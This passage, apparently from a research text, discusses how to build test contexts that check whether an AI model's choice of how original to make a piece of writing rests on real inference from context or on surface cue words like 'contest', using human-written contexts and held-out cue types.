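Single words such as "contest" or "shop-bought" can give the answer away in the test's contexts, as they can in the training contexts, and this may be worse when models write the contexts. Arai and Ren had 16 people write situations for some of the questions and compared them with GPT-4o's. The people tended to write cautiously and leave some room for other readings, while GPT-4o often made the implied meaning too explicit. A test of originality should therefore use contexts written by people or taken from real conversations with the users' permission. Researchers should also keep whole types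 of cue out of training and use them in the test. For example, they could train an assistant on examples about contests and greeting cards, then test whether it draws the inference from rejected drafts or from the kind of app it is running in.

The most informative contexts contain a familiar cue that is misleading or irrelevant. A user might write, "I'm judging a poetry contest tonight and I'm running late, so I need a birthday verse for my neighbor." The contest explains the hurry but has no bearing on how original the verse should be. If novelty rises from 0.30 to 0.44 with this remark, almost as much as it rose after the story about last year's card, the assistant is probably reacting to the word "contest". Researchers can check this by removing the contest and keeping the hurry. If novelty falls back to 0.30, the word caused the rise.
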